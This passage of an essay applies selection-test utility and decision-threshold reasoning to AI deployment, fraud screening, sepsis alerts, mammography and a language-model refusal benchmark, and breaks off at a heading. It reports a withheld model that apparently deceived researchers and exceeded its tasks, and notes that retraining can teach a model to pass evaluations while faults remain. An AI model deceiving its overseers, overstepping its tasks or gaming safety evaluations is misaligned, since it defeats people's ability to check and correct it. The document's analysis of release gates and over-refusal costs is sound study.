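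Suppose the employer in the worked case already selects people with a method whose validity is 0.20. If the new test replaces that method, the formula should use the difference between the two validities, 0.15, instead of 0.35. The testing still costs $75,000, so the selection utility drops by 58% to $3,074,572, even though the test itself hasn't changed. This drop is typical, since Michael Sturman found in 2000 that published estimates fell by 59% on average, according to personnelSelectionUtility.

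The effect can be larger when the new test measures much the same thing as the old ones. Sturman and Judge studied 296 secretaries at a factory in the American Midwest, where the company already used six tests of office skills, such as typing and filing, and calculated the value of adding two short tests of mental ability. Compared with random hiring, the two new tests had a combined validity of 0.38 and were worth $98,732 in the first year. But the six existing tests already had a validity of 0.33, and all eight together reached only 0.40. The new tests therefore added 0.07, which was worth $15,776, less than a sixth as much.

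One of the two tests was worth $75,961 a year compared with random hiring, but only $1,034 compared with the existing tests. When Sturman and Judge weighted nine aspects of the job equally instead of using one overall rating, the test added no validity and lost the company $1,642, so an employer who relied on the comparison with random hiring would have bought a useless test.

Overlap can also make a test more useful. Sturman and Judge cite a textbook example in which one test has a validity of 0.60, another has a validity of zero, and the two correlate at 0.50. Together they have a validity of 0.69. The second test helps because it measures something irrelevant that also affects scores on the first, so the employer can correct for it. A new test's validity on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it will contribute, which may be more or less than that validity suggests.

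Both tests and AI systems should be compared with current practice. The Department for Work and Pensions compares its fraud model with random checks, but if its staff could find suspicious requests using a few simple rules, the model's contribution would be its advantage over those rules. A driverless car's crash rate means little without a comparison with human drivers, and a new language model should be credited only with what it does better than the model people already use.

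### Why the formula struggles with rare errors

Even for ordinary hiring, SDy is hard to estimate. Cabrera and Raju describe a common method in which supervisors estimate the yearly value of an employee at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of performance, and the average gap between these values is used as SDy. Supervisors often give very different answers. A simpler rule sets SDy at 40% of average salary. The percentile method tends to give figures about 1.8 times as large, and according to personnelSelectionUtility, estimates from plausible methods can differ by a factor of two or more. Since SDy multiplies the whole gain, doubling it doubles the gross value of the test.

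If SDy in the worked case were $25,000 instead of $50,000, the gain over the existing method would be about $1.5 million, a fifth of the original $7.27 million. The employer should still buy the test, because it would pay for itself as long as SDy was above roughly $1,200. A very uncertain estimate can be good enough for a decision if even the pessimistic end of its range supports the same choice.

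Managers were often unconvinced by these estimates. Gary Latham and Glen Whyte found in 1994 that managers were less likely to support a new selection method after seeing an estimate of its monetary value. The result held even when an expert explained the calculation and answered questions, though the expert later suggested that he had come across as a salesman. Other researchers failed to replicate the finding, and some got better reactions with clearer explanations. But none of the studies that Cabrera and Raju review found strong support for estimating value this way. I don't blame the managers much, because the standard estimate was often more than double what it should have been.

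The problem is deeper for rare, severe errors because the formula assumes that the value of a person's work rises in a straight line with their test score. In practice, analysts also assume normal distributions. Suppose that each year one in 1,000 of a bank's traders loses $100 million. The expected loss is $100,000 per trader per year, twice the SDy in the worked case. Yet supervisors who describe traders at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles will leave out this loss, because a trader who causes it is far below the 15th percentile. The bank could then calculate a high return on a test that predicts ordinary trading profits but doesn't help identify the trader who might ruin it.

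When the outcome is yes or no, a test's validity depends on the base rate and can be much lower when the outcome is rare. For the fraud-screening system from the first section, the correlation between being flagged and being a fraudster is 0.53 among real claimants, but 0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of fraudsters and honest people. The Taylor-Russell model treats validity and the base rate as separate inputs, which relies on its assumption of normal distributions. personnelSelectionUtility calls normality "a modelling assumption, not a fact" and advises analysts to check how much their results depend on it.

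The formula also leaves out the disappointment and lost earnings of the applicants the employer rejects. Suppose 500 people apply for 100 jobs and the employer selects among them with a test of validity 0.35. According to the table for a 50% base rate, it hires 70 satisfactory people, against 50 with random selection. But 250 of the applicants were satisfactory, so the 400 it rejects include 180 satisfactory people. The employer loses nothing by rejecting them, since it has filled its vacancies.

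That may be tolerable in hiring, where a rejected applicant can usually try elsewhere. It is much less tolerable when "selection" means stopping a family's benefits, since a false flag can do far more harm to the person flagged than to the agency. Cronbach and Gleser acknowledged this limit. Roach quotes their remark that test theory was "relevant chiefly to institutional decisions".

Some later models did include the people affected. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists argued about what would make a selection test fair to minority applicants, and many of their proposals were statistical rules for comparing groups. Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su instead proposed in 1975 that the employer should have to state openly how much it values each outcome for each group. In 1976, Cronbach himself distinguished the interests of the employer, the applicant and the applicant's group. Utility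 theory can show what follows from a set of values, but someone still has to choose those values, and Cronbach warned that the theory could not be expected to "crank out a just answer" about who should get scarce places.

### Choosing a model when staff are scarce

When AI systems direct people's attention, those people often have limited capacity to respond. A hospital may have software that identifies patients at risk but only one person to check on them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, April 2026) studies how to choose the software and its settings in such cases.

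In Chan and colleagues' model, an algorithm gives each person a score and flags those above a threshold. A flag makes someone more likely to ask for a service, such as a screening appointment, but some people who were not flagged ask for it too. If more people ask than there are places, the service chooses among them at random. The researchers measure success by the number of people who need the service and get it.

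They give an example with 100 people and 20 places. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for the service unprompted, and a 60% chance if flagged. The algorithm ranks everyone perfectly by their probability of needing it, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected results are:

| Share of people flagged | Requests | Places filled | People served who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
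| 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills every place exactly, but eight of the requests come from unflagged people with a fairly low chance of needing the service. Flagging 30% does slightly better, because the extra high-risk requests displace some of those. At 40%, the benefit disappears because the newly flagged people are less likely to need help. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a large system, the best policy always flags at least enough people to fill the places and sometimes flags more. A threshold chosen from the algorithm's error rates alone will usually be wrong, because it doesn't change with the number of places.

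The choice of algorithm also depends on capacity. Developers often compare algorithms by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, from flagging nobody to flagging everybody. But a hospital that can check only a few patients uses only a few of those thresholds, so an algorithm can have the higher AUC because it performs well at thresholds the hospital will never use.

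Chan and colleagues tested this with records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. They compared two algorithms that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A widely available commercial model had an AUC of 0.826, and one they trained themselves had an AUC of 0.806. They simulated a physician assistant who was responsible for 200 patients per shift and could check between 10 and 100 of them.

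When the assistant could check at most 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC led to more patients with sepsis getting timely checks, by 13.1% on average and by as much as 22.8%. The threshold mattered even more, as common fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved with the same algorithm. To make up a 40% loss without changing the threshold, the hospital would need about 67% more staff time.

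These gains are simulated, and they depend on estimates of how staff respond to alerts, which the researchers got by consulting a clinician. The result held up fairly well when the assistant gave priority to high-scoring patients instead of choosing at random. The paper establishes that the ranking of two algorithms can reverse when capacity changes, so a buyer can't assume that the one with the best accuracy metrics will help the most patients.

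However, the measure of success has the same gap as the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula. Checking a healthy patient counts against the system only because it takes a place that a sick patient could have used. If the intervention were an invasive procedure or a fraud investigation, the measure would have to count the harm to people selected by mistake separately, and leaving some places empty might then be better.

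### The release gate as a selection test

A developer's safety evaluation is also a selection test. The candidate systems are the applicants, releasing a system is equivalent to hiring it, and the developer, as the employer, wants to know what share of the released systems are safe.

Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate systems are unsafe and the developer releases 95. Even if its evaluation is perfect and all 5 rejected systems are unsafe, the developer still releases the other 15 unsafe systems, which make up 15.8% of those released. This is the Taylor-Russell ceiling again, since at these rates no evaluation can make more than 84.2% of released systems safe.

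The Taylor-Russell model also gives the results for an imperfect evaluation:

| Share of candidates released | Unsafe among released, validity 0 | Unsafe among released, validity 0.50 | Unsafe among released, perfect evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 18% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 0% |

A mediocre evaluation that rejects a fifth of candidates leaves a smaller share of unsafe systems in use than a perfect one that rejects a twentieth. A developer that spends heavily on better tests but rejects almost no candidates therefore gets little safety for its money. The selection ratio is also easier for outsiders to understand than most evaluation scores, so it would be useful for developers to publish what share of candidates they reject.

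A high release rate is compatible with a good evaluation. If only 1% of candidates were unsafe, a developer with a perfect evaluation could reject them all and release the other 99%. If the evaluation instead had a validity of 0.50 and the developer rejected the lowest-scoring 5%, it would catch just over a third of the unsafe systems. About 93% of the systems it rejected would be safe, so it would be under pressure to reject fewer.

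Requiring a system to pass several different evaluations can make the gate stricter. personnelSelectionUtility gives an example from hiring in which 60% of applicants are satisfactory and the employer uses two tests, each with a validity of 0.70, that correlate at 0.50. If the employer sets the pass marks so that 20% of applicants pass both tests, 97% of those hired are satisfactory, compared with 85% if half of applicants pass both. Using two tests helps partly because they measure different things, but the benefit also depends on how many applicants the employer is willing to reject.

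Testing a model differs from hiring in an important way because a developer can resubmit a rejected model. If an unsafe model has an independent 70% chance of failing an evaluation each time, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts without being changed. In practice, developers retrain a model before testing it again, which may fix the fault. But retraining may also teach the model to pass the evaluation while the fault remains, and in that case the evaluation becomes less valid with every round.

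An evaluation's validity may also be hard to measure. An employer can see how new staff perform after a year, but a developer may not learn for a long time whether a released system was safe, and it never sees how a rejected one would have behaved in use. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, address a similar problem in awarding research grants, where there may be no agreement on what counts as success. They show how to calculate a minimum error rate from how consistently different judges rate the same applicant. By their formula, if the reliability of the judges' average rating is 0.5 and a funder supports half the applicants, a quarter of the winners don't belong in the top half. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, since judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Developers who use several graders to score a model's behaviour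 could make the same calculation.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests and acted beyond the tasks it had been given.

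The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's selection ratio is below 100% and that the company will give up a planned launch. It is much weaker evidence about the models that passed. OpenAI released three others that month, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, but four cases are far too few to estimate a selection ratio, and outsiders can't count the versions a developer drops before naming them publicly. A rejection may mean that the evaluation is good at catching unsafe models, or that unsafe models are common enough for even a poor evaluation to catch one sometimes.

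Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so if OpenAI was wrong to hold back its successor, they lost only the improvement, and only until a better model arrived. If OpenAI had released a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, customers would have faced the full extent of any harm it caused. That difference is a reason to make the gate strict, and how strict depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one.

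## Putting a price on each kind of error

If a developer thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one, it should hold back any model that has at least a 5% chance of being unsafe. The short calculation behind that figure works equally well for decisions about benefit claims or patients.

Let B be the gain from a correct flag and C the price of a false one. Both compare flagging a case with leaving the same case alone. If p is the probability that the case truly has the property, flagging it brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Flagging is worthwhile when the gain is at least as large as the loss, which rearranges to:

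flag if p ≥ C / (B + C)

For the developer, flagging a model means holding it back, so B is 19, C is 1 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so both can be measured in pounds or in units of B. If B and C are equal, as they are when errors are scored by accuracy, the threshold is 50%.

At these prices, the developer would do better to release nothing than to use the release gate in the previous section, even with a perfect evaluation. The gate let through 80 safe models and 15 unsafe ones, so the releases would do 80 units of good and 285 units of harm (15 × 19).

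### Thresholds in medicine and machine learning

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer made this rule well known in medicine, where the decision is whether to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same formula with H in place of C.

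*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but causes a stroke or another serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effects are as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking for anyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at that risk it prevents a heart attack in 1% of people, the same rate at which it causes side effects. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how to account for the patient's own values by multiplying the harm by how bad the patient thinks it is relative to the disease. A patient who thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a heart attack should take the drug only if their risk is above 20%.

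Doctors can often run a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the patient's chance of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because treatment would still be justified after a negative result. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a 20% chance of disease, and a harmless test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The test is then useful for patients whose chance of disease is between about 3% and 69%. An organisation can use the same reasoning to decide which of an AI system's cases to send to a human reviewer, with the review as the test.

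Djulbegovic and colleagues say doctors have seldom used the threshold model because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. They attribute part of the gap to double counting, which occurs when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent.

In computer science, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the rule using a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each decision in each true state. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, so in effect they use a threshold of 50%. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, then using its probabilities to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

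One of Elkan's examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the payment:

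| Payment | Gain from refusing a fraud (B) | Price of refusing a legitimate payment (C) | Refuse if the probability of fraud is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $20.20 | 40% |
| $100 | $120 | $22 | 15% |
| $1,000 | $1,020 | $40 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | $10,020 | $220 | 2.1% |

The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment even if it is 95% sure that the payment is legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring different entries in the matrix from different baselines. A fraud department might credit its system with £1,000 for each fraud it stops and also charge it £1,000 for each fraud it misses. But these outcomes differ by only £1,000, so the department would count the same money twice and tolerate twice as many false flags as it should.

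The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients equally well, so its AUC would not change. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4%, and might decline a biopsy he needed.

### The break-even price of a fraud screen

A deployment decision concerns all of a system's flags together. The screening system from the first section finds 4,500 fraudsters and flags 9,950 honest claimants, so compared with checking nobody, its value is 4,500 × B − 9,950 × C. Ignoring running costs, the department should deploy it only if this value is positive, which means a false flag must cost less than 4,500/9,950, or about 0.45, of the gain from a correct one. If catching a fraudster is worth £1,000, a false flag must cost less than £452.

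Running costs lower this limit. If it costs £50 for staff to review each of the 14,450 flagged files, the reviews cost £722,500 in total and the break-even price falls to £380.

The break-even price, in units of B, equals the odds that a flag is right, so it rises with the base rate. The same system would have a break-even price of 0.09 if 0.1% of claimants were committing fraud and 2.0 if 2.2% were. A department that knew only that the base rate was in that range could not tell whether a false flag had to cost less than £90 or less than £2,000.

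HMRC used travel records to open 23,794 Child Benefit enquiries, of which about 14,000 turned out to be mistaken. Even if all the others were correct, the exercise was worthwhile only if the harm from stopping an eligible family's payments was less than about 0.7 times the benefit of stopping an ineligible family's. HMRC later introduced a month's notice, which left this limit about the same but reduced the harm from each mistake.

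A system can be worth deploying as a whole while many of its flags do more harm than good. Suppose that 4,450 of the screening system's flags each have an 80% chance of being right, while the other 10,000 each have a 9.4% chance. At a price of 0.40, the whole system is worth as much as catching 520 fraudsters with no false flags. But at that price a flag is worth raising only if its chance of being right is above 29%, which rules out the 10,000 weak flags. If the department drops them, it catches 3,560 fraudsters instead of 4,500 but falsely flags only 890 people instead of 9,950, and the system's value rises from 520 to 3,204.

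If positives are rare and false positives are expensive, few systems will be worth using. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (Agosta and Horton, 2023) describes a factory where 2% of widgets are good. Selling a good widget is worth 50 and selling a bad one loses 70, so without a model the factory should sell nothing. A model improves on this only if it accepts good widgets at more than 68.6 times the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Agosta and Horton test a simple rule and a more complex model, and both barely meet this threshold. The complex model is worth slightly more per widget, but it would cost more to run.

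### Comparing systems over a range of prices

When people disagree about the price, an evaluator can calculate the results for every price that someone might reasonably hold. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a graph for this purpose. It plots a measure called net benefit against the threshold probability, which stands for the price:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × C / B

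Both shares are fractions of all cases. The ratio C / B converts false positives into the same units as true positives. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

Suppose the fraud department could also use a stricter version of its system, which catches 60% of fraudsters and flags 0.2% of honest claimants. It makes 3,000 correct flags and 1,990 false ones per million claimants. The table gives the net benefit, also per million claimants. A value of 1,000 is as good as catching 1,000 fraudsters without flagging any honest claimants.

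| Price of a false flag, as a share of B | Original system | Stricter system | Checking everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,301 | 2,960 | −14,900 |
| 0.10 | 3,505 | 2,801 | −94,500 |
| 0.30 | 1,515 | 2,403 | −293,500 |
| 0.60 | −1,470 | 1,806 | −592,000 |
| 2.00 | −15,400 | −980 | −1,985,000 |

The original system is better at prices below 0.19, and the stricter one at prices from 0.19 to 1.51. Above 1.51, the department should use neither. Checking everybody beats the original system only if a false flag costs less than about 1/2000 of the gain from a correct one.

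In medicine the usual alternative may be to intervene on everybody. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have an aggressive cancer, and a further test detects 40% of these cancers while wrongly flagging 10% of the other men. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the further test has a net benefit of 3 cancers per 100 men, while doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of zero.

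For thresholds below about 7%, giving everyone a biopsy is better than using the test. The study's statistical model, which combines several markers, has the highest net benefit at every threshold above 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues consider lower thresholds implausible for a painful procedure that carries a risk of sepsis, so doctors with quite different priorities can agree to use the model.

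### A mammography trial where the price hardly mattered

In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI software sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and it highlighted suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the main counts, from which the number of false alarms follows:

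| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for further examination | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. The AI group, which was slightly larger, had 76 more cancers found and seven more false alarms. Because the false alarm rates were equal, AI-supported screening was better on these two measures whatever prices are put on missed cancers and false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

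The trial's margin of error allows for a false alarm rate up to 11% higher with AI support, and for an increase in cancer detection as small as 9%. If both pessimistic figures were true, AI support would produce about 3.6 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. It would then be worthwhile only if the harm of a false alarm were less than 0.28 times the benefit of finding a cancer. Standard screening already produces 2.9 false alarms for each cancer found, so most people who accept screening would probably accept this ratio too.

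Some of the cancers that screening finds grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and neither count includes the harm of treating them unnecessarily. Over two years of follow-up, doctors diagnosed 82 further cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to ecancer, a difference that was not statistically significant. This brought the number of known cancers to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal. Some of the 65 extra cancers presumably had counterparts in the control group that would be diagnosed later, but others might never have caused symptoms.

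In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took the more optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These characteristics are encouraging, but they can't show how many of the cancers would have become dangerous. Including unnecessary treatment in the comparison requires both a price for it and an estimate of how often it happened.

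The result was even clearer in Denmark's screening programme, where with AI support detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and the false positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But this was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

### When a language model should decline to answer

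A language model can avoid a wrong answer by declining to give one, but an unnecessary refusal has a price too. In October 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, published a benchmark of 15,000 questions with a separate price for a wrong answer to each. Half are answerable questions from 17 existing datasets, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half are questions that a model should decline, for example because they leave out necessary information. A response scores as follows:

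| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 |
| Refusal of a question that the model should decline | +1 |
| Refusal of an answerable question | −C_R, normally −2 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer to a question the model should decline | −L, which differs between questions |

To set L, the researchers built 18,750 groups of four questions. Language models picked the question in each group where a wrong answer would have the worst consequences for an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would have the mildest. Two models judged each group, and the researchers added more if their choices differed. A statistical model then turned the choices into a single scale.

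Comparisons like these determine only the ratios between costs, so Lei and colleagues had to choose the unit. They set the median L at 2, citing psychological evidence that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The costs then range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1.

Suppose a model has an answer to an answerable question and the probability that it is right is p. Answering scores p − (1 − p) × L on average, and refusing scores −C_R. The model should therefore answer if

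p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

One question in the benchmark asks when a piece of evidence is hearsay. Its L is 4.77, so a model should answer if it is at least 48% sure. For an answerable question with the highest L, the model should be at least 97% sure. If L is 2 or less, the threshold is zero or below, so a wild guess is at least as good as a refusal. This is because an unnecessary refusal carries the same penalty as a median wrong answer.

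The formula assumes that the model assigns a 100% probability to the question being answerable. If that probability is only 50%, the model's best choice can be very different. For a question with an L of 2, it should then refuse unless it assigns a 100% probability to its answer being right, given that the question is answerable.

The researchers tested 20 models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. The overall measure, UtilityAUC, averages a model's score over different limits on how many of its responses count, with refusals replacing the rest. It runs from 0 for the worst possible performance to 1 for the best. These are six of the results, with a column added for the share of all 15,000 questions that each model handled correctly:

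| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Other questions correctly declined | All questions handled correctly | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 76.8% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 76.0% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 70.2% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 0.730 |
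| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 0.635 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than any other model, but came 14th on utility. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash came first. Sol attempted more questions, which helped it in fields where errors carried a small penalty, while Gemini's caution helped it where the penalty was larger. When asked for the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands, with no diagnosis given, Sol named a drug and Gemini declined to answer. Gemini also declined the hearsay question, which Sol answered correctly.

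Prices explain only part of the gap between these two models. Gemini 3.6 Flash also made fewer errors, handling 76.8% of all the questions correctly to Sol's 68.7%. Gemini's lead depends heavily on the half of the benchmark that calls for refusal, so Sol would do better if far fewer questions in real use needed refusing. Comparing two Gemini models gives better evidence that prices matter, because Gemini 3 Flash handled more questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash but had a slightly lower utility.

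The ranking also depends on C_R, the price of an unnecessary refusal. It changed little when Lei and colleagues varied C_R between 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially at 16 and above, where Sol rose. A company whose users have no other source of help might therefore choose a different model than a company whose staff can easily take over.

More reasoning did not reliably raise utility. When the researchers turned on reasoning for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, the share of answerable questions it got right rose from 60.5% to 73.7%. But the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined fell from 82.1% to 57.6%, and its utility fell from 0.748 to 0.691. Models were also not good at weighing their own errors. For three of the four models tested, telling them to weigh the consequences of a wrong answer worked less well than simply telling them to answer only when confident.

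Language models set the prices, so the researchers compared those prices with the judgements of 25 master's and doctoral students on 1,500 questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. This is decent support for the order of the prices, but it doesn't show that the worst error is about 50 times as bad as the median one. The students were also imagining the harm from a wrong medical or legal answer, and people who have suffered such harm might rank the questions differently.

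### Where prices come from

To price deaths, governments often use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that value for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At this value, if an AI medical adviser's error gave a patient an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the error would cost $1,420, before counting any pain or illness.

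With a price like this, a developer can also work out a break-even error rate. If a system brought $10 million of benefits a year and its only serious errors were fatal, it would break even at 0.7 expected deaths a year. Many people would find that unacceptable, which suggests that a value based on small risks to many people leaves out something they care about when a system kills someone.

Official values of a life can change quickly. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. The commission withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

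Compensation awards can be used to price harms short of death. US federal law, for example, allows up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment in most cases. But a legal maximum may be well below the harm done, and average payouts understate the harm if many victims never claim. The size of the harm doesn't depend on whether an organisation has a duty to compensate the people it harms.

Surveys can ask people to compare harms directly, as UtilityBench did with its student judges. Another method is to infer the price from what professionals already do, which *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes as relatively straightforward in medicine. For instance, standard screening in the Swedish trial found 262 cancers and raised 765 false alarms. Ignoring other harms and expenses, a health service that considers this screening worthwhile must price a false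 alarm at less than 0.34 times the gain from finding a cancer. But existing practice may be a mistake, and the people who chose it usually don't go through the extra examinations.

The people harmed by an error often know the most about how bad it is. Vickers and colleagues describe how a patient with young children may be far more worried about missing a cancer than about an unnecessary biopsy, while an older patient may feel the opposite. Each patient can apply their own price, but a fraud department has to choose one policy for everybody. It could still ask people it had wrongly investigated how the letters, delays and missed rent affected them. A price that fits a household's first false flag may be too low for its third. Claimants have a reason to put the price high and the department has a reason to put it low, so it would help to hear from both and check their accounts against records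 of debts and evictions.

### Declining to name a price

People often object that all such prices are arbitrary, or that some harms have no price. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* describes the gains and losses from medical decisions as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar argument. It stopped calculating the monetary value of the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The agency said the practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026).

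Planet Detroit reports that W. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, objected that the administration was assigning a value of zero to the lives that regulations save. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin replied that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits. But the power plant rule that introduced the change contains no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch.

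Viscusi's charge is too strong in general, because an agency can take deaths seriously without converting them into dollars. But its decisions still imply a limit on the dollar value it places on preventing a death. Suppose a rule would cost $500 million and prevent 100 deaths, with no other effects. An agency that rejects the rule is acting as if preventing a death is worth less than $5 million, and one that adopts it is acting as if it is worth at least that much. Likewise, a department that runs the fraud screen is acting as if a false flag does less than 0.45 times as much harm as a correct flag does good, even if nobody there has discussed it.

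Someone who believes that no gain could justify a particular harm in effect gives that harm an infinite price. The threshold for acting is then 100%, so they can accept only a system that never causes the harm. This position is coherent, but it rules out almost every AI system and most of the human procedures those systems might replace.

The objection that precise prices are usually spurious is correct, since nobody can show that a false flag costs £437 and not £460. But a deployment decision rarely needs that much precision, and if the developer reports a break-even price, people can see how precise the estimate has to be.

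Suppose the department and a welfare rights charity are arguing about the fraud screen, which has a break-even price of £452. If the department thinks a false flag costs £50 and the charity thinks it costs £300, they disagree by a factor of six, but both should support deployment. If the charity's figure is £2,000, because stopped payments can lead to eviction, they disagree about deployment, but they only need to settle whether an average false flag does more or less than £452 of harm. They can look at how long payments stop and how many affected households fall behind on rent. The department could also keep paying claimants while it checks their files, which might bring even the charity's estimate below £452.

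## Errors that fall on the same people

The fraud department's break-even price of £452 applies to an average false flag. At that price, twelve false flags against one household count as no worse than one against each of twelve households, although the single household may be out of savings by the third letter and behind on its rent by the sixth. The concentration of errors is the degree to which they fall on the same people or groups, and an error rate does not measure it.

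Errors can fall on the same people in different ways. A system may be wrong more often about one group, such as older job applicants. It may be wrong about the same person every time it runs. Or the systems of many organisations may all be wrong about the same person, so going elsewhere doesn't help.

### A higher error rate in one group

Suppose a fifth of honest claimants have irregular earnings, and the screening system flags 3% of them but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, or 9,950 false flags, but 5,970 of those flags (60%) fall on the fifth with irregular earnings.

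A flag is also weaker evidence of fraud for irregular earners, as DWP found for some age groups in its model for benefit advances. If fraud is equally common among irregular earners and everyone else, and the system catches 90% of it in both groups, only 13% of flags on irregular earners are correct, compared with 47% of flags on everyone else. If a correct flag is worth £1,000, the break-even price of a false flag is about £151 for irregular earners and £905 for everyone else. Someone who prices a false flag at £300 should therefore support using the system on most claimants but oppose using it on irregular earners, even though it passes the test for the population as a whole.

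### Twelve monthly runs

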